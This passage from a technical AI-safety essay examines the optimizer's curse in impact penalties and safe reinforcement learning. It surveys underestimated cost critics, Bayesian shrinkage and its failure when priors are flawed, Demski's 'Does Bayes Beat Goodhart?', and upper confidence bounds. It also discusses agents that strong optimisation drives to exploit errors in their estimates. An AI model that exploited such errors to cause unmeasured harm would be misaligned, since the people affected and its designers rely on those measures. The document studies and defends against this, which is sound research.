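In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) had already found the same bias in SAC-Lag, an algorithm that also learns from data collected by earlier versions of its policy. They approximated the true cost by running each policy for 100 episodes. In two example tasks, SAC-Lag severely underestimated cost and often exceeded the limit. Learning from old data tends to make the errors larger, because the critic must predict the cost of actions that earlier policies rarely took.

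Both papers attribute the bias to the minimum inequality. Wu and colleagues also describe a second problem. If the true cost is above the limit but the prediction is below it, the algorithm lowers λ when it should raise it. An impact penalty with a fixed λ would not have this problem, so the violations in these studies may overstate what the optimizer's curse alone would cause.

A third study, *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026), found the bias mainly at the start of training, when agents underestimated cost and exceeded the limit. The study used five navigation tasks in which costs are rare, because the agent incurs one only when something goes wrong. Changing how the agents explored made little difference on these tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimation is the main obstacle when costs are rare.

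Some of this early bias probably comes from a lack of collisions in the training data rather than from selection. A critic trained on few collisions will predict few, even for actions chosen at random. All three studies measure the total error, whatever its source. To isolate the optimizer's curse, they would have had to compare the errors for actions the agents chose with those for actions the agents rejected.

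### How bootstrapping compounds the error

Cost critics learn by bootstrapping, which means that they learn partly from their own later estimates. In the simplest version, when the agent is trying to reduce cost, the critic adjusts its prediction for an action towards

c + γ × min Q̂_c(s′, a′).

Here c is the cost the agent just observed, γ is the discount factor, and the minimum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. This minimum tends to be too low, so the critic also learns to underestimate the cost of the earlier action.

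Suppose the parcel robot passes through a series of rooms, each with three ways to continue that have equal side effects. The robot's estimate of the side effects for each way has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the robot always takes the way with the lowest estimate. In the last room, the estimate for the chosen way is on average 0.085 too low. In the room before, the robot makes another selection error of the same size, and the error from the last room is added to it after discounting by γ = 0.99, so the estimate is 0.17 too low. Ten rooms from the end, it is 0.81 too low. If the rooms never ended, the underestimate would approach 0.085/(1 − 0.99) = 8.5, a hundred times the error from a single choice.

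The algorithms that Gao and colleagues tested gradually shift their policies towards actions with a lower predicted cost. They do not compute an explicit minimum, but the effect is similar. Wu and colleagues add that a low estimate becomes a learning target for other states and actions, so the error can spread to situations where the agent had no misleading choice.

Experience partly corrects the bias. When an agent takes an action whose harm it underestimated, it observes the actual harm and can raise its estimate. When it overestimates an action's harm, it tends to avoid the action and learns nothing new about it. The agent therefore corrects its most dangerous errors, but only after causing some of the harm.

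This correction depends on observing the cost. Gao and colleagues used noise-free costs in their experiments and warn that costs in real applications may be noisy. An impact penalty has a more basic difficulty, because the agent can't observe its true impact. An AUP agent that pushes a crate never observes what it could have attained by leaving the crate alone at that moment. It has to estimate this, and a wrong estimate could last longer than a wrong prediction of an observed cost. But AUP's absolute value also overstates small impacts, and a cost critic has no comparable upward bias. The size of the underestimate in these studies therefore can't be carried over to AUP.

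### Whether better estimates reduce violations

If underestimated costs cause violations, raising the estimates should reduce violations. Wu and colleagues tested this by replacing the predicted cost with an upper confidence bound, the average prediction of several critics plus twice their standard deviation. In the same two tasks, the agent then generally overestimated cost and kept to the cost limit better. But it also rejects some safe policies, which can reduce its reward.

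Gao and colleagues made a more targeted correction. Their method, MICE, stores unsafe states that the agent has visited and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. It reduces this extra cost if the critic starts to overestimate. They tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four tasks in which a simulated robot had to run without exceeding a speed limit, with six training runs per method. The gap between predicted and true cost shrank to nearly zero. In the navigation tasks, violations fell significantly, and rewards were similar to or higher than competing methods' rewards. In the running tasks, MICE agents stayed within the cost limit throughout training.

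Any extra cost could make an agent more cautious, so this result does not show that better estimates were responsible. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the extra cost with fixed amounts of 3, 5 and 15. Rewards fell, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3. This suggests that where the agent adds caution matters, not only how much it adds.

They also trained two critics and used the higher prediction. This reduced the underestimate but did not remove it, which they attribute to the remaining correlation between the critics. MICE was more accurate and led to fewer violations. However, it uses observed costs to decide which states to remember and how much to correct the critic, so a designer could not apply it unchanged to an impact penalty, where the agent does not observe true impact.

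Li and colleagues' method, COX-Q, combines the predictions of several critics and limits how much cost the agent risks while exploring. Its error settled near zero in the navigation tasks. The other methods compared, several of which also try to prevent underestimation, were either too cautious or unstable.

They also tested COX-Q in a driving simulator, with 2,000 test runs per scenario. The table compares it with CAL, the full method that Wu and colleagues developed from their upper confidence bound.

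| Scenario | Collisions with CAL | Collisions with COX-Q |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 186 | 99 |
| Intersection | 23 | 12 |
| T-junction | 36 | 21 |

Collisions fell by about half with COX-Q, but this is weak evidence about estimation error. Li and colleagues trained each policy only once, and COX-Q changes how the agent explores as well as how it predicts cost.

### Adding known errors to the estimates

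An error's effect is easier to measure when the researcher chooses the error. Kim and Jang (2026) did so in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, which studies choices from a fixed list of strategies. They did not train an agent to make the choice, but the problem closely resembles an impact budget.

In Kim and Jang's main example, a planner chooses one of 21 strategies for treating patients with sepsis. The goal is to maximise survival while keeping the number of treatments within a limit. A simulator gives each strategy's true survival rate and average number of treatments. Kim and Jang add errors to these figures and count a violation whenever the chosen strategy's true average number of treatments exceeds the limit.

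The simplest rule they test is to pick the strategy with the best estimated outcome among those whose estimated average cost is within the budget. They describe this point-estimate rule's weakness as an instance of the optimizer's curse. The table shows how often the rule violated the budget, averaged over a range of budgets.

| Error added to the estimates | Violations |
|---|---|
| None | 12.8% |
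| Mean-zero noise in cost only | 14.0% |
| Mean-zero noise in outcome only | 6.3% |
| Mean-zero noise of 30% in both | 6.8% |
| One-sided cost underestimate of up to 50%, as well as noise | 28.9% to 88.7% |

Even without added noise, the rule sometimes broke the budget because it estimated each average cost from a limited sample. Adding noise to the costs made violations slightly more common, as expected from the optimizer's curse. The effect may be small because Kim and Jang added the noise to the individual cost samples rather than to their average. If the noise is independent from one sample to the next, it largely cancels in the average.

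Noise in the outcome estimates had the opposite effect and halved violations. With accurate outcome estimates, the rule reliably picks the best strategy that appears to be within budget, and the cost of that strategy is often very close to the limit. A small cost error can then admit a strategy that is slightly over budget. Noise in the outcome estimates often leads the rule to a different strategy, further from the limit. However, it also made the planner's choices worse, increasing the shortfall in survival from 0.5 to 3.9 percentage points.

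A systematic underestimate of cost was much more damaging than noise. Kim and Jang added it on top of the mean-zero noise, so the last row does not isolate its effect. But noise in both estimates had lowered violations, so the noise cannot explain the increase in violations.

They also tested a stricter rule, called a chance constraint, which admits a strategy only if its estimated probability of exceeding the budget is at most 20%. This rule never violated the budget under mean-zero noise of up to 30%. When costs were underestimated by 10%, it still had no violations, but it violated the budget 0.7% of the time at 30%, 9.2% at 40% and 33.1% at 50%. At 30%, the point-estimate rule had 87 times as many violations. However, the stricter rule's survival rate was 14 to 18 percentage points below that of the best strategy with an average cost within the budget.

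Two further results agree with the earlier calculations about the number of options and the amount of noise. With 15% noise, the point-estimate rule violated the budget in 8.0% of cases with 21 strategies to choose from and in 4.6% with seven. Kim and Jang then replaced the added errors with those of a model trained on simulated patient records. The rule violated the budget 18.6% of the time with 1,000 records and 2.9% with 5,000.

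When Kim and Jang gave one type of model more data in a simulated tumour treatment problem, violations did not fall. The model underestimated costs by about 14% on average. In another problem, which combined real intensive-care data with simulated outcomes, a model underestimated costs by only 5.3% on average, but its errors for individual strategies ranged from −28% to +79%. The point-estimate rule violated the budget in more than 90% of cases, and the chance constraint failed in 12% to 15%. The small average error gave little protection because the planner carried out a single strategy, whose error could be much larger.

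### AUP's results in SafeLife

SafeLife is a harder test of AUP than the gridworlds because it has billions of possible states instead of dozens, and many possible side effects per level instead of one. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) rewards the agent for building or removing patterns of cells. Disturbing the fragile green patterns nearby doesn't change the reward. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been if the agent had done nothing.

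Wainwright and Eckersley use this score only for testing. An agent trained on it would learn to protect green cells, which would be little evidence of whether it could avoid side effects in general. In their experiments, agents trained for reward completed their tasks but tended to cause large side effects.

Turner and colleagues compared agents trained with and without the AUP penalty on four SafeLife tasks. Both groups learned from the task reward using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm.

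| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

AUP reduced side effects in every task and clearly lowered reward in only one. These agents relied on learned value estimates with unknown errors, so a penalty does not need to be accurate to be useful. However, Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels used for training, and AUP does not prevent an agent from doing damage while it is still learning.

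They also tried a much simpler penalty, based on how many cells differed from the starting state. The agent trained with it caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent in two of the tasks but earned less reward in all four. Where new cells appeared at random, it usually earned no reward, because much of the penalty came from changes it didn't cause.

One experiment gives weak evidence that worse estimates lead to more side effects. Turner and colleagues varied the length of the screen summary behind AUP's auxiliary goals from 1 to 64 numbers. In most settings, agents caused more side effects when the summary was longer. Goals based on longer summaries were also harder to learn, which presumably made the value estimates less accurate. Noisier impact estimates could therefore explain the extra side effects, but changing the summary also changes the goals themselves, so we can't tell from this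 experiment which was responsible.

The side-effect score measures damage to the green cells, not the error in the agent's computed penalty. To measure the optimizer's curse in AUP, a researcher would need the exact penalty for every available action, and would then compare the average error over all actions with the average error over the chosen ones. Neither the SafeLife experiments nor the cost studies make this comparison. It should be feasible in a gridworld with dozens of states, where a computer can calculate every attainable value exactly.

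## How does Bayesian shrinkage correct the estimate, and when does it fail?

Shrinkage moves a noisy impact estimate toward a prior mean, the impact the agent would expect of an action before estimating it. Noisier estimates move further. If the agent's prior and noise model are both right, the chosen action is on average as harmful as its corrected estimate, however many actions the agent compares. If either is wrong, part of the underestimate can remain, and this remaining error grows with the number of actions.

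### The posterior mean

Suppose that true impacts across the available actions follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. This distribution is the prior. The estimate Î for an action with true impact I is also normal, with mean I and standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of I given the estimate is proportional to

exp(−(I − μ)² / (2τ²)) × exp(−(Î − I)² / (2σ²)).

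The first factor favours impacts near the prior mean, and the second favours impacts near the estimate. Their product is again a normal curve. Its mean is the value of I at its peak, where

(μ − I)/τ² + (Î − I)/σ² = 0.

Solving for I gives the posterior mean, or shrunk estimate:

shrunk estimate = μ + w(Î − μ), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The shrinkage weight w is the share of the estimate's distance from the prior mean that the agent keeps. It is 1 for a perfect estimate and close to 0 for a very noisy one.

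In the following example, the prior mean is 5 and the spread τ is 2. As before, figures without a named source come from direct calculation.

| Action | Estimated impact | Noise σ | Weight w | Shrunk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 2.2 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 3.8 |

Action B has the lower raw estimate, but A has the lower shrunk estimate, so the agent should take A if only impact counts. There is still an 18% chance that B is less harmful. Shrinkage also lowers high estimates, so an estimate of 9 for B would shrink to 6.2.

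Smith and Winkler proposed Bayesian corrections of this kind and described them as "disciplined skepticism". The correction is especially useful when some estimates are much noisier than others. In an earlier example, an agent chose among five mild actions (true impact 10, noise 2) and five harmful ones (true impact 40, noise 30), and took a harmful one slightly more than half the time. Suppose the agent doesn't know which actions are harmful, but gives every action a prior with the mean (25) and standard deviation (15) of the ten true impacts. It then takes a harmful action less than 1% of the time, because a harmful action would need a raw estimate of about −60 to be chosen.

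### Why choosing no longer biases the estimate

Let D stand for everything the agent knows when it chooses, including all the impact estimates and task values. Let S(a) be the average true impact of action a given D. The proof that choosing by S leaves no expected underestimate has three steps:

1. For any given D, the agent's choice â is fixed, because it depends only on D.
2. Given D, the average true impact of â is therefore S(â), by the definition of S.
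3. The average of I(â) − S(â) is zero for every D, so it is zero overall.

The second step does not hold for raw estimates, because they are correct on average for a given true impact but not for a given set of estimates. The proof does not depend on the number of actions or the shape of the distributions. In the normal model with independent actions, S is the shrunk estimate above, because the estimates for other actions carry no information about this action's impact.

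The result also applies to impact budgets. In the earlier example with 900 harmful and 100 mild actions, about 60 harmful and 69 mild ones passed the cap of 4, and their average true impact was 5.7. If the agent knows how common each type is and applies the cap to the posterior mean, an action passes only if its raw estimate is below −0.6. About 4 harmful and 26 mild actions then pass, and their average true impact is 3.0, which equals the average of their posterior means. But the agent also rejects three quarters of the mild actions.

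Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, prove a similar result for companies that launch only the product changes that did well in an experiment. Conditioning on selection divides the joint density of true effects and estimates by the probability of being selected. It divides the density of the estimates by the same probability, which therefore cancels in Bayes' rule and leaves the posterior unchanged. In 10,000 simulated experiments with a correct prior, the raw estimates of the selected changes were too high on average, while the errors of the shrunk estimates centred on zero whatever the selection threshold.

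The result does not hold if someone discards part of the data. Mudd and colleagues give the example of a company that tests one product change several times and estimates its effect from only the successful tests. A robot would make the same mistake if it estimated one route's impact ten times and kept only the lowest figure. With the prior and noise of action B above, shrinking that figure as if it were an ordinary single estimate would still leave an average underestimate of 1.4, so the robot should use all ten figures.

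### What shrinkage does to the penalised score

If every estimate is equally noisy, w is the same for every action. Putting the shrunk estimate into the penalised score gives

U − λ(μ + w(Î − μ)) = U − λwÎ − λ(1 − w)μ.

With shrinkage, the agent therefore subtracts only λw for each unit of estimated impact, plus a fixed λ(1 − w)μ for any action other than inaction. Inaction has no penalty because its impact is zero by definition.

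In the earlier example with routes A, B and C, where λ = 1, μ = 10 and w = 0.5, the weight on Î becomes 0.5 and the charge is 5. These changes correct the robot's two mistakes, taking route B instead of A and taking route C instead of doing nothing.

The charge affects only the comparison with inaction. The lower weight changes the ranking of the other actions by making the agent *less* sensitive to measured impact. With 100 actions and u, τ, σ and λ all equal to 1, the action with the best raw score is on average 1.45 units more useful and 1.45 units less harmful than the mean action. The action with the best shrunk score is 2.05 units more useful but only 1.02 units less harmful. Its true net score is higher (3.07 instead of 2.90 above the mean) because the agent no longer gives up task value for reductions in measured impact that are half error, but the action does 0.42 units more harm.

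A designer who cares more about low damage than about the exact exchange rate can raise λ to compensate. In this example, doubling λ brings the weight on Î back to 1. The agent then ranks its actions as it did before shrinkage, but its impact forecasts are correct and the charge for acting still applies.

If the noise differs between actions, the noisier estimates get a lower weight and a higher charge. At λ = 1, the charge is 0.3 for action A in the first table and 3.5 for action B. An agent that knows little about an action must therefore expect more task value from it before choosing it over inaction.

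### When task value predicts impact

More useful actions often have more impact, as the quick route past the vases does. Two actions with the same impact estimate then differ in expected impact if one is more useful. The agent should shrink each estimate toward the mean impact of actions that are equally useful:

μ + ρ(τ/u)(U − ū).

Here ρ is the correlation between task value and true impact, and ū is the average task value. Knowing U also reduces the variance of true impact to τ²(1 − ρ²), which replaces τ² in the formula for w.

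In the earlier example with ρ = 0.5, u = 2, τ = σ = 1, λ = 0.75 and 100 actions, the raw estimate for the chosen action is 0.99 too low on average. If the agent shrinks every estimate toward the same mean, the chosen action's estimate is still 0.67 too low, because the agent has chosen an unusually useful action and ignored what its usefulness implies about its harm. If the agent also takes task value into account when shrinking the estimates, the average underestimate is zero.

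The two versions of shrinkage choose almost equally good actions, with true net scores 4.21 above the mean in both cases. The choice between them matters when the agent compares the best action with inaction or with a budget. An agent that ignores the link between usefulness and harm will sometimes act when it should have done nothing.

### Learning the prior from the estimates

Designers rarely know μ and τ in advance, but empirical Bayes methods let them obtain the prior from the estimates. The mean of many estimates is close to μ, and their variance is close to τ² + σ², so a designer who knows σ² can subtract it to get τ². Suppose a robot's estimates for a large number of routes have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5. Then τ² is about 6.25 − 2.25 = 4, and w is about 0.64. Shrinkage moves an estimate of 1 to about 2.4.

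A hierarchical model gives μ and τ their own priors, so the correction reflects how little a small set of estimates reveals about them. Gelman notes that Smith and Winkler and his own group both used hierarchical models to address the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler studied one choice among many options with different levels of uncertainty, while Gelman's group studied many choices between two options.

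Mudd and colleagues, who work at Meta, fit the prior to a collection of past experiments. They choose the prior variance that makes the past estimates most probable. Their hybrid method then adjusts this variance for each new estimate. If an estimate is a distance d from the prior mean, its prior variance becomes

(d² + τ²) / 4.

An unusual estimate thus gets a wide prior and shrinks less. With τ = σ = 1, uniform shrinkage halves each estimate's distance from the mean, so a distance of 10 units becomes 5, while the hybrid method reduces it only to 9.6. The hybrid method's correction tends to zero as estimates get more extreme.

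The researchers simulated three kinds of mistake in the prior or the analysis:

| Mistake | Uniform shrinkage | Hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| The prior mean is zero, but true effects average more | Gets worse as true effects grow | More accurate than raw estimates throughout |
| True effects have heavier tails than the prior | Worse than raw estimates in extreme cases | More accurate than raw estimates throughout |
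| Selection also uses a second metric that the analysis ignores | Shrinks far too much when the metrics are strongly correlated | Less biased than uniform shrinkage at high correlation, but with a larger squared error |

The last mistake resembles that of an agent that selects partly by task value but ignores it when estimating impact.

They also used 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. The average gap between the first estimate and the repeat result was 1.280 thousandths for raw estimates, 1.121 for uniform shrinkage (12% smaller) and 1.012 for the hybrid method (21% smaller). The repeat results are also noisy, so no correction could remove the whole gap.

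These results concern benefits, and the method can be dangerous when applied to harms. Mudd and colleagues set the prior mean to zero because most product changes have small effects. Shrinking estimates toward zero is cautious for benefits, but for harms it makes every action look safer. With w = 0.5, an estimated impact of 8 would become 4.

The hybrid method also barely corrects extreme estimates, including the extremely low ones that an impact penalty favours. If true impacts and noise are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of 100 estimates is on average 1.8 too low. Uniform shrinkage with the correct prior removes this error, while the hybrid method leaves an underestimate of about 1.0. The hybrid method therefore protects against one kind of wrong prior but corrects these estimates less well when the simple prior is right.

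### When the noise figure is wrong

Suppose τ is 1 and the true noise is 2, but the agent believes the noise is 1. It keeps half of each estimate's distance from the prior mean when it should keep a fifth. If it takes the action with the lowest of 100 estimates, that action's raw estimate is on average 5.6 below the prior mean and its true impact is 1.1 below, so the underestimate is 4.5. Shrinkage with the wrong weight moves the estimate to 2.8 below the mean and leaves an underestimate of 1.7.

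In general, if only impact counts, the remaining underestimate is

(weight used − correct weight) × √(τ² + σ²) × mₙ,

where σ is the true noise. The table applies this formula to the example.

| Number of actions | Underestimate without shrinkage | Underestimate with the wrong weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 8.7 | 3.3 |

The wrong shrinkage weight removes 62.5% of the error for any number of actions, so the remaining 37.5% grows with the number of actions at the same rate as the original underestimate.

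The agent can detect that something is wrong, because it expects its estimates to have a standard deviation of about 1.4 but finds one of about 2.2. However, the agent cannot tell from this spread whether its value for τ or σ is wrong. If it trusts its value for the noise (σ) and uses empirical Bayes, it attributes the extra variation to real differences between actions. It then raises τ to 2 and w to 0.8, which doubles the remaining underestimate to 3.4.

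Mudd and colleagues recommend simulating data from the fitted model and comparing them with the real data. With only one estimate per action, this check would not catch this error, because the fitted model reproduces the spread of the estimates exactly. The agent needs a second, independent estimate of each action. The true impact cancels in the difference between the two estimates, which has variance 2σ². A second estimate still cannot reveal a blind spot that both estimates share.

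Assuming too much noise is usually safer than assuming too little. If the agent in the example assumed that the noise was 4, the chosen action's shrunk estimate would be 0.8 too high, and the agent might refuse some useful work. Assuming too much noise is less safe when the prior mean is too low, because heavier shrinkage pulls every estimate closer to that mean. Suppose a robot learned a prior mean of 5 in ordinary homes and now works in a museum, where the average impact is 15. With w = 0.2, its shrunk estimates are on average 8 too low, even for actions chosen at random. Methods that need no prior avoid this error, although Berman and colleagues found none that was best for every purpose.

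### Rare impacts and rare errors

An extremely low estimate can mean that an action is unusually safe or that the estimate is unusually wrong. The right correction depends on which is more common. If true impacts have heavy tails and the noise is normal, the agent should largely believe extreme estimates, as it does under the hybrid method. If the noise has heavier tails than the true impacts, the agent should largely ignore them. The results of El-Mhamdi and Hoang also depend on the tail of the error.

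The earlier example of the failing sensor shows how much the noise model can matter. With 1,000 actions, the agent almost always chose an action for which the sensor had failed and read zero, so the true impact averaged 10, the same as for a random choice. Shrinking every estimate by the same weight would not help, because the zeros would still be the lowest.

An agent that knows how the sensor fails would treat a reading of zero as uninformative and estimate that action's impact at the prior mean of 10. It would then choose the action with the lowest of the other readings, whose true impact would average about 0.01. The data and the prior are the same in both cases, and only the agent's model of the error differs.

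This success depends on the agent knowing that the sensor fails by returning exactly zero. If the sensor sometimes returned a small random number instead, the agent could not tell a failure from a safe action, and it would shrink low readings much further toward 10.

### Rare kinds of action

A prior that fits most actions can make shrinkage underestimate the harm of a rare kind of action. Suppose the robot's prior has a mean of 5 and a spread of 2, which fits almost everything it does. Using a solvent on painted furniture has a true impact of 20, and the robot's estimates of that impact are unbiased with a noise of 3. Shrinkage lowers the average estimate from 20 to 9.6. Under an impact budget of 10, the raw estimate would almost always rule out the solvent, but the shrunk estimate allows it more often than not.

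A more subtle version appears in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. Its example concerns a prediction model for assigning refugees to two locations, one of which is rare in the data, and the error overstates the benefit of assignment. The same mathematics can hide harm. Suppose a robot nearly always cleans with a soft brush and has hardly ever used a hard one. With either brush, the damage relative to an average surface is b times x, where x is the surface's fragility (normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The error arises as follows:

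1. Because nearly all the data come from the soft brush, the model cannot tell whether damage depends on fragility alone or on fragility combined with the soft brush.
2. Ridge regression, a method that shrinks a model's coefficients toward zero, splits the effect evenly between the two explanations.
3. The predictions for the soft brush are correct, because the two halves add up to b. For the hard brush, the model predicts only half of b.
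4. The robot therefore uses the hard brush on every surface of above-average fragility, where it expects half as much extra damage as it causes.

The average underestimate over all surfaces is about 0.2b. The model still does well in tests on past data because the hard brush rarely appears there. Training a second model on separate data does not help, because ridge regression produces the same error. The ordinary optimizer's curse, by contrast, disappears if the designer re-estimates the chosen action with independent noise.

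In the paper's simulation of a refugee programme where no assignment policy can raise employment, the gains estimated using prediction models were around 60%. Several sources of error contribute to this figure, so it does not measure the effect of shrinkage alone.

The standard fix is to give each kind of action its own prior mean. A hierarchical model does this, but it also shrinks the mean of a kind with little data toward the general mean. Suppose the average impacts of different kinds of action typically differ by about 5. If the robot has one earlier estimate for solvents, and that estimate is 20, the model's estimate of their average impact is 14.9. With ten earlier estimates averaging 20, it rises to 19.3. A few observations of a rare kind are therefore valuable, if someone has recognised it as a separate kind.

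An agent that searches widely tends to have few such observations about the actions for which it most needs them. The *AISC team report* (2023), from the research programme AI Safety Camp, argues that the best-scoring actions usually lie away from the region where designers have plenty of data about true value. The agent then has to rely heavily on its prior.

### How search finds flaws in the prior

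Yudkowsky objects that the Bayesian remedy assumes a perfect prior and perfect estimates of the noise. If either has a large flaw somewhere, a search over a very wide range of options will probably find and magnify it.

Shrinkage can fail even when the agent misjudges the noise for very few actions. Suppose the agent's prior is correct, with τ = 1, and the agent believes the noise is 1 for every action, but for one action in a thousand it is 10. The agent shrinks every estimate halfway toward the prior mean and takes the action with the lowest result. The chance that it takes one of the misjudged actions is about 4% with 100 actions, 28% with 1,000 and 95% with 10,000. With 10,000 actions, the chosen action's shrunk estimate is typically 7 or 8 units below the prior mean, although its true impact is close to average. A test on randomly chosen actions would rarely include one of the misjudged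 ones.

Small errors in the prior also matter, even if they average zero. Suppose τ and σ are both 1, and the agent's prior mean for each action is off by an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. Half of that error enters the shrunk estimate, where it acts as new noise. With 100 actions, the agent still underestimates the chosen action's harm by 0.72 on average, and with a million, by 1.40. The agent could treat these errors as another source of noise and shrink its estimates further, but it would need to know how large the errors are.

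Without shrinkage, the two underestimates would be 1.77 and 3.44, so even this flawed prior removes well over half of the error. The objection therefore shows that shrinkage loses its guarantee when the prior is imperfect, not that shrinkage is useless. How serious this failure is depends on the size of the worst flaws and how many options the agent can reach.

### Does Bayes beat Goodhart?

In the post *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski responds to Stuart Armstrong's claim that an AI system can overcome Goodhart's law by properly accounting for its uncertainty about what people value. Demski had once claimed that Bayesian reasoning overcomes the kind of Goodhart effect that noise produces, but he withdraws that claim in the post.

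Demski objects that the usual proof treats the prior as objectively correct. If the prior is wrong, an agent can see its estimates err repeatedly in the same direction, and Bayesian updating does not guarantee that it will ever correct them. Many Bayesian guarantees need only the weaker assumption, called realizability, that at least one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true. Demski considers this unrealistic too, because the agent is a small part of a world far more complicated than any probability distribution it can use.

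He thinks calibration handles noise better. He calls an agent calibrated if nobody can improve its estimates by systematically raising or lowering those of a given size. For example, if options with an estimated value above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average, a calibrated agent lowers those estimates, and its new top choice might be an option estimated at 0.989.

A designer could calibrate an impact penalty by measuring the actual damage from the agent's actions. In the earlier example with two routes, the designer compared only the totals and added 1 to every estimate. Grouping the deliveries by estimate would have shown that estimates of 8 and 12 both correspond to a true impact of 10. The designer does not need data on the rejected routes, because in this example the robot's choice of a route adds no information about its impact once the estimate is known.

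The method requires someone to measure true impact, which the agent often cannot observe. Demski also concedes that calibration helps little with extreme values the agent has rarely seen, and a wide search tends to produce such values.

One commenter asked why overestimation matters if the highest-scoring option is still the best one. Demski replied that calibration can change the ranking, as in the example with 0.99. Even a correction that preserves the ranking can matter earlier, such as when an agent decides whether to pay to keep access to a group of options whose value it tends to overestimate.

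Demski's other main argument concerns uncertainty about which objective is right. If optimising one approximately correct objective is dangerous, he asks why optimising a weighted average of several would be safe, since the average is also only approximately correct. The average may withstand more optimisation before it fails, but he sees this as a difference of degree.

Suppose an agent considers three impact measures plausible and gives them weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The third measure is the correct one.

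| Plan | Impact by the first measure | By the second | By the third | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 20 | 6 |
| Q | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The agent chooses plan P, which causes an impact of 20. The correct measure was among its hypotheses and had substantial weight, but the other two outweighed it. Demski suggests, as a first approximation, that an objective needs more than half of the total weight before the agent is certain to consider it at all. He adds that the real situation should be better, because plausible objectives often agree.

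According to a reply apparently written by Armstrong, this worst case arises only if value is roughly proportional to resources. If losing something important sharply reduces value, the agent will avoid plans that sacrifice it. In the table, if the third measure rated plan P at 60 because the damage is irreversible, the plan's average would rise to 18 and the agent would choose Q. This defence requires designers to know that some losses are steep and to account for this in the measures.

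*When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) also describes a case in which an agent can do no better than follow the most likely objective. The agent must choose one of several levers, only one of which gives a reward, and it never learns whether it chose correctly. Pulling the lever most likely to give the reward may often fail, but no other strategy has a higher expected reward.

Another commenter proposed that the agent should ask its overseers whenever a plan scores very badly under a plausible objective. The true objective would not need to be among the agent's hypotheses, as long as some hypothesis gave a very low score to every plan that the true one would. Demski answers that asking questions has diminishing returns. Eventually, no available evidence will separate the agent's remaining hypotheses, and it will then optimise their average as hard as it can. He expects the highest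 scores to come from unfamiliar plans, because there are more of them and their scores vary more between hypotheses. A very low score under one objective can still be outweighed by the scores under the others.

As an alternative to the average, Demski mentions multiplying the values that the different objectives assign, each raised to the power of its weight. An agent using this rule can never gain by reducing any of these values to zero, but he expects the rule to have problems of its own. He says that nobody has yet made a clear case that maximising expected value remains safe under strong optimisation, though he does not claim that it is wrong.

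## What else reduces the underestimate?

Shrinkage needs a prior over impacts. An agent without one can add a safety margin to uncertain estimates, check its choice with a new estimate, search less, or adjust the penalty weight after it observes harm. Of these methods, only searching less puts a bound on harm that the impact measure misses entirely.

### Upper confidence bounds

An upper confidence bound is a deliberately high estimate. The designer trains an ensemble, a group of models that each estimate the same impact, and the agent scores an action as

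U − λ(mean estimate + k × standard deviation of the estimates).

The standard deviation measures how much the models disagree, and k sets the size of the margin. If the noise is normal and the disagreement correctly reflects the size of the noise, the bound at k = 2 is above the true impact for about 98% of actions.

In *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use such a bound for cost critics. They argue that errors in predicted reward don't matter as long as the agent still ranks its actions correctly. An underestimated cost is more dangerous because it can make an unsafe policy appear within budget. Their algorithm therefore compares the upper bound, instead of the mean prediction, with the budget.

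If every action is equally noisy, the margin is the same for all of them, so it doesn't change their ranking. It changes only how they compare with inaction or with a cap. The earlier budget example had 900 harmful and 100 mild actions, and the noise and the cap were both 4. The table shows how many of these actions pass when the agent applies the cap to the upper bound. Figures without a named source come from direct calculation.

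| Margin k | Highest mean estimate that passes | Harmful actions that pass | Mild actions that pass | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 60 | 69 | 47% |
| 1 | 0 | 5.6 | 31 | 15% |
| 2 | −4 | 0.2 | 6.7 | 3% |

At k = 2 the agent almost never accepts a harmful action, but it also rejects 93% of the mild ones. A designer could get exactly the same result by lowering the cap to −4.

The margin is more useful when the noise differs between actions. In the earlier example with five mild actions and five harmful but much noisier ones, the agent took a harmful one slightly more than half the time. If it chooses by the upper bound, this falls to about 11% at k = 1 and to less than 1% at k = 2. However, the margin also makes the agent avoid safe actions it knows little about. If it chose between the five mild actions and one harmless action with a noise of 30, it would take the harmless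 one about 60% of the time without a margin but only 5% at k = 2.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, noting that the bound leaves fewer policies to choose from. The earlier results for cost critics showed the same trade-off, with fewer violations but lower reward.

Choosing the action with the best bound also brings back some of the optimizer's curse. If all actions are equally harmful and equally noisy, the margin covers the average underestimate only if k is at least mₙ. A k of 2 is enough for 10 actions but not for 100, so a designer who fixes k at 2 will have too small a margin if the agent later searches many more actions.

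The method's main weakness is that disagreement does not reveal errors that all the models share. Suppose each model's error has a standard deviation of 1, and the errors of any two models for the same action have a correlation of r. In a large ensemble, the error of the mean has a standard deviation of √r, while the models' estimates for an action have a standard deviation of only √(1 − r) around their mean. The table shows what happens when an agent chooses among 100 equally harmful actions with k = 2.

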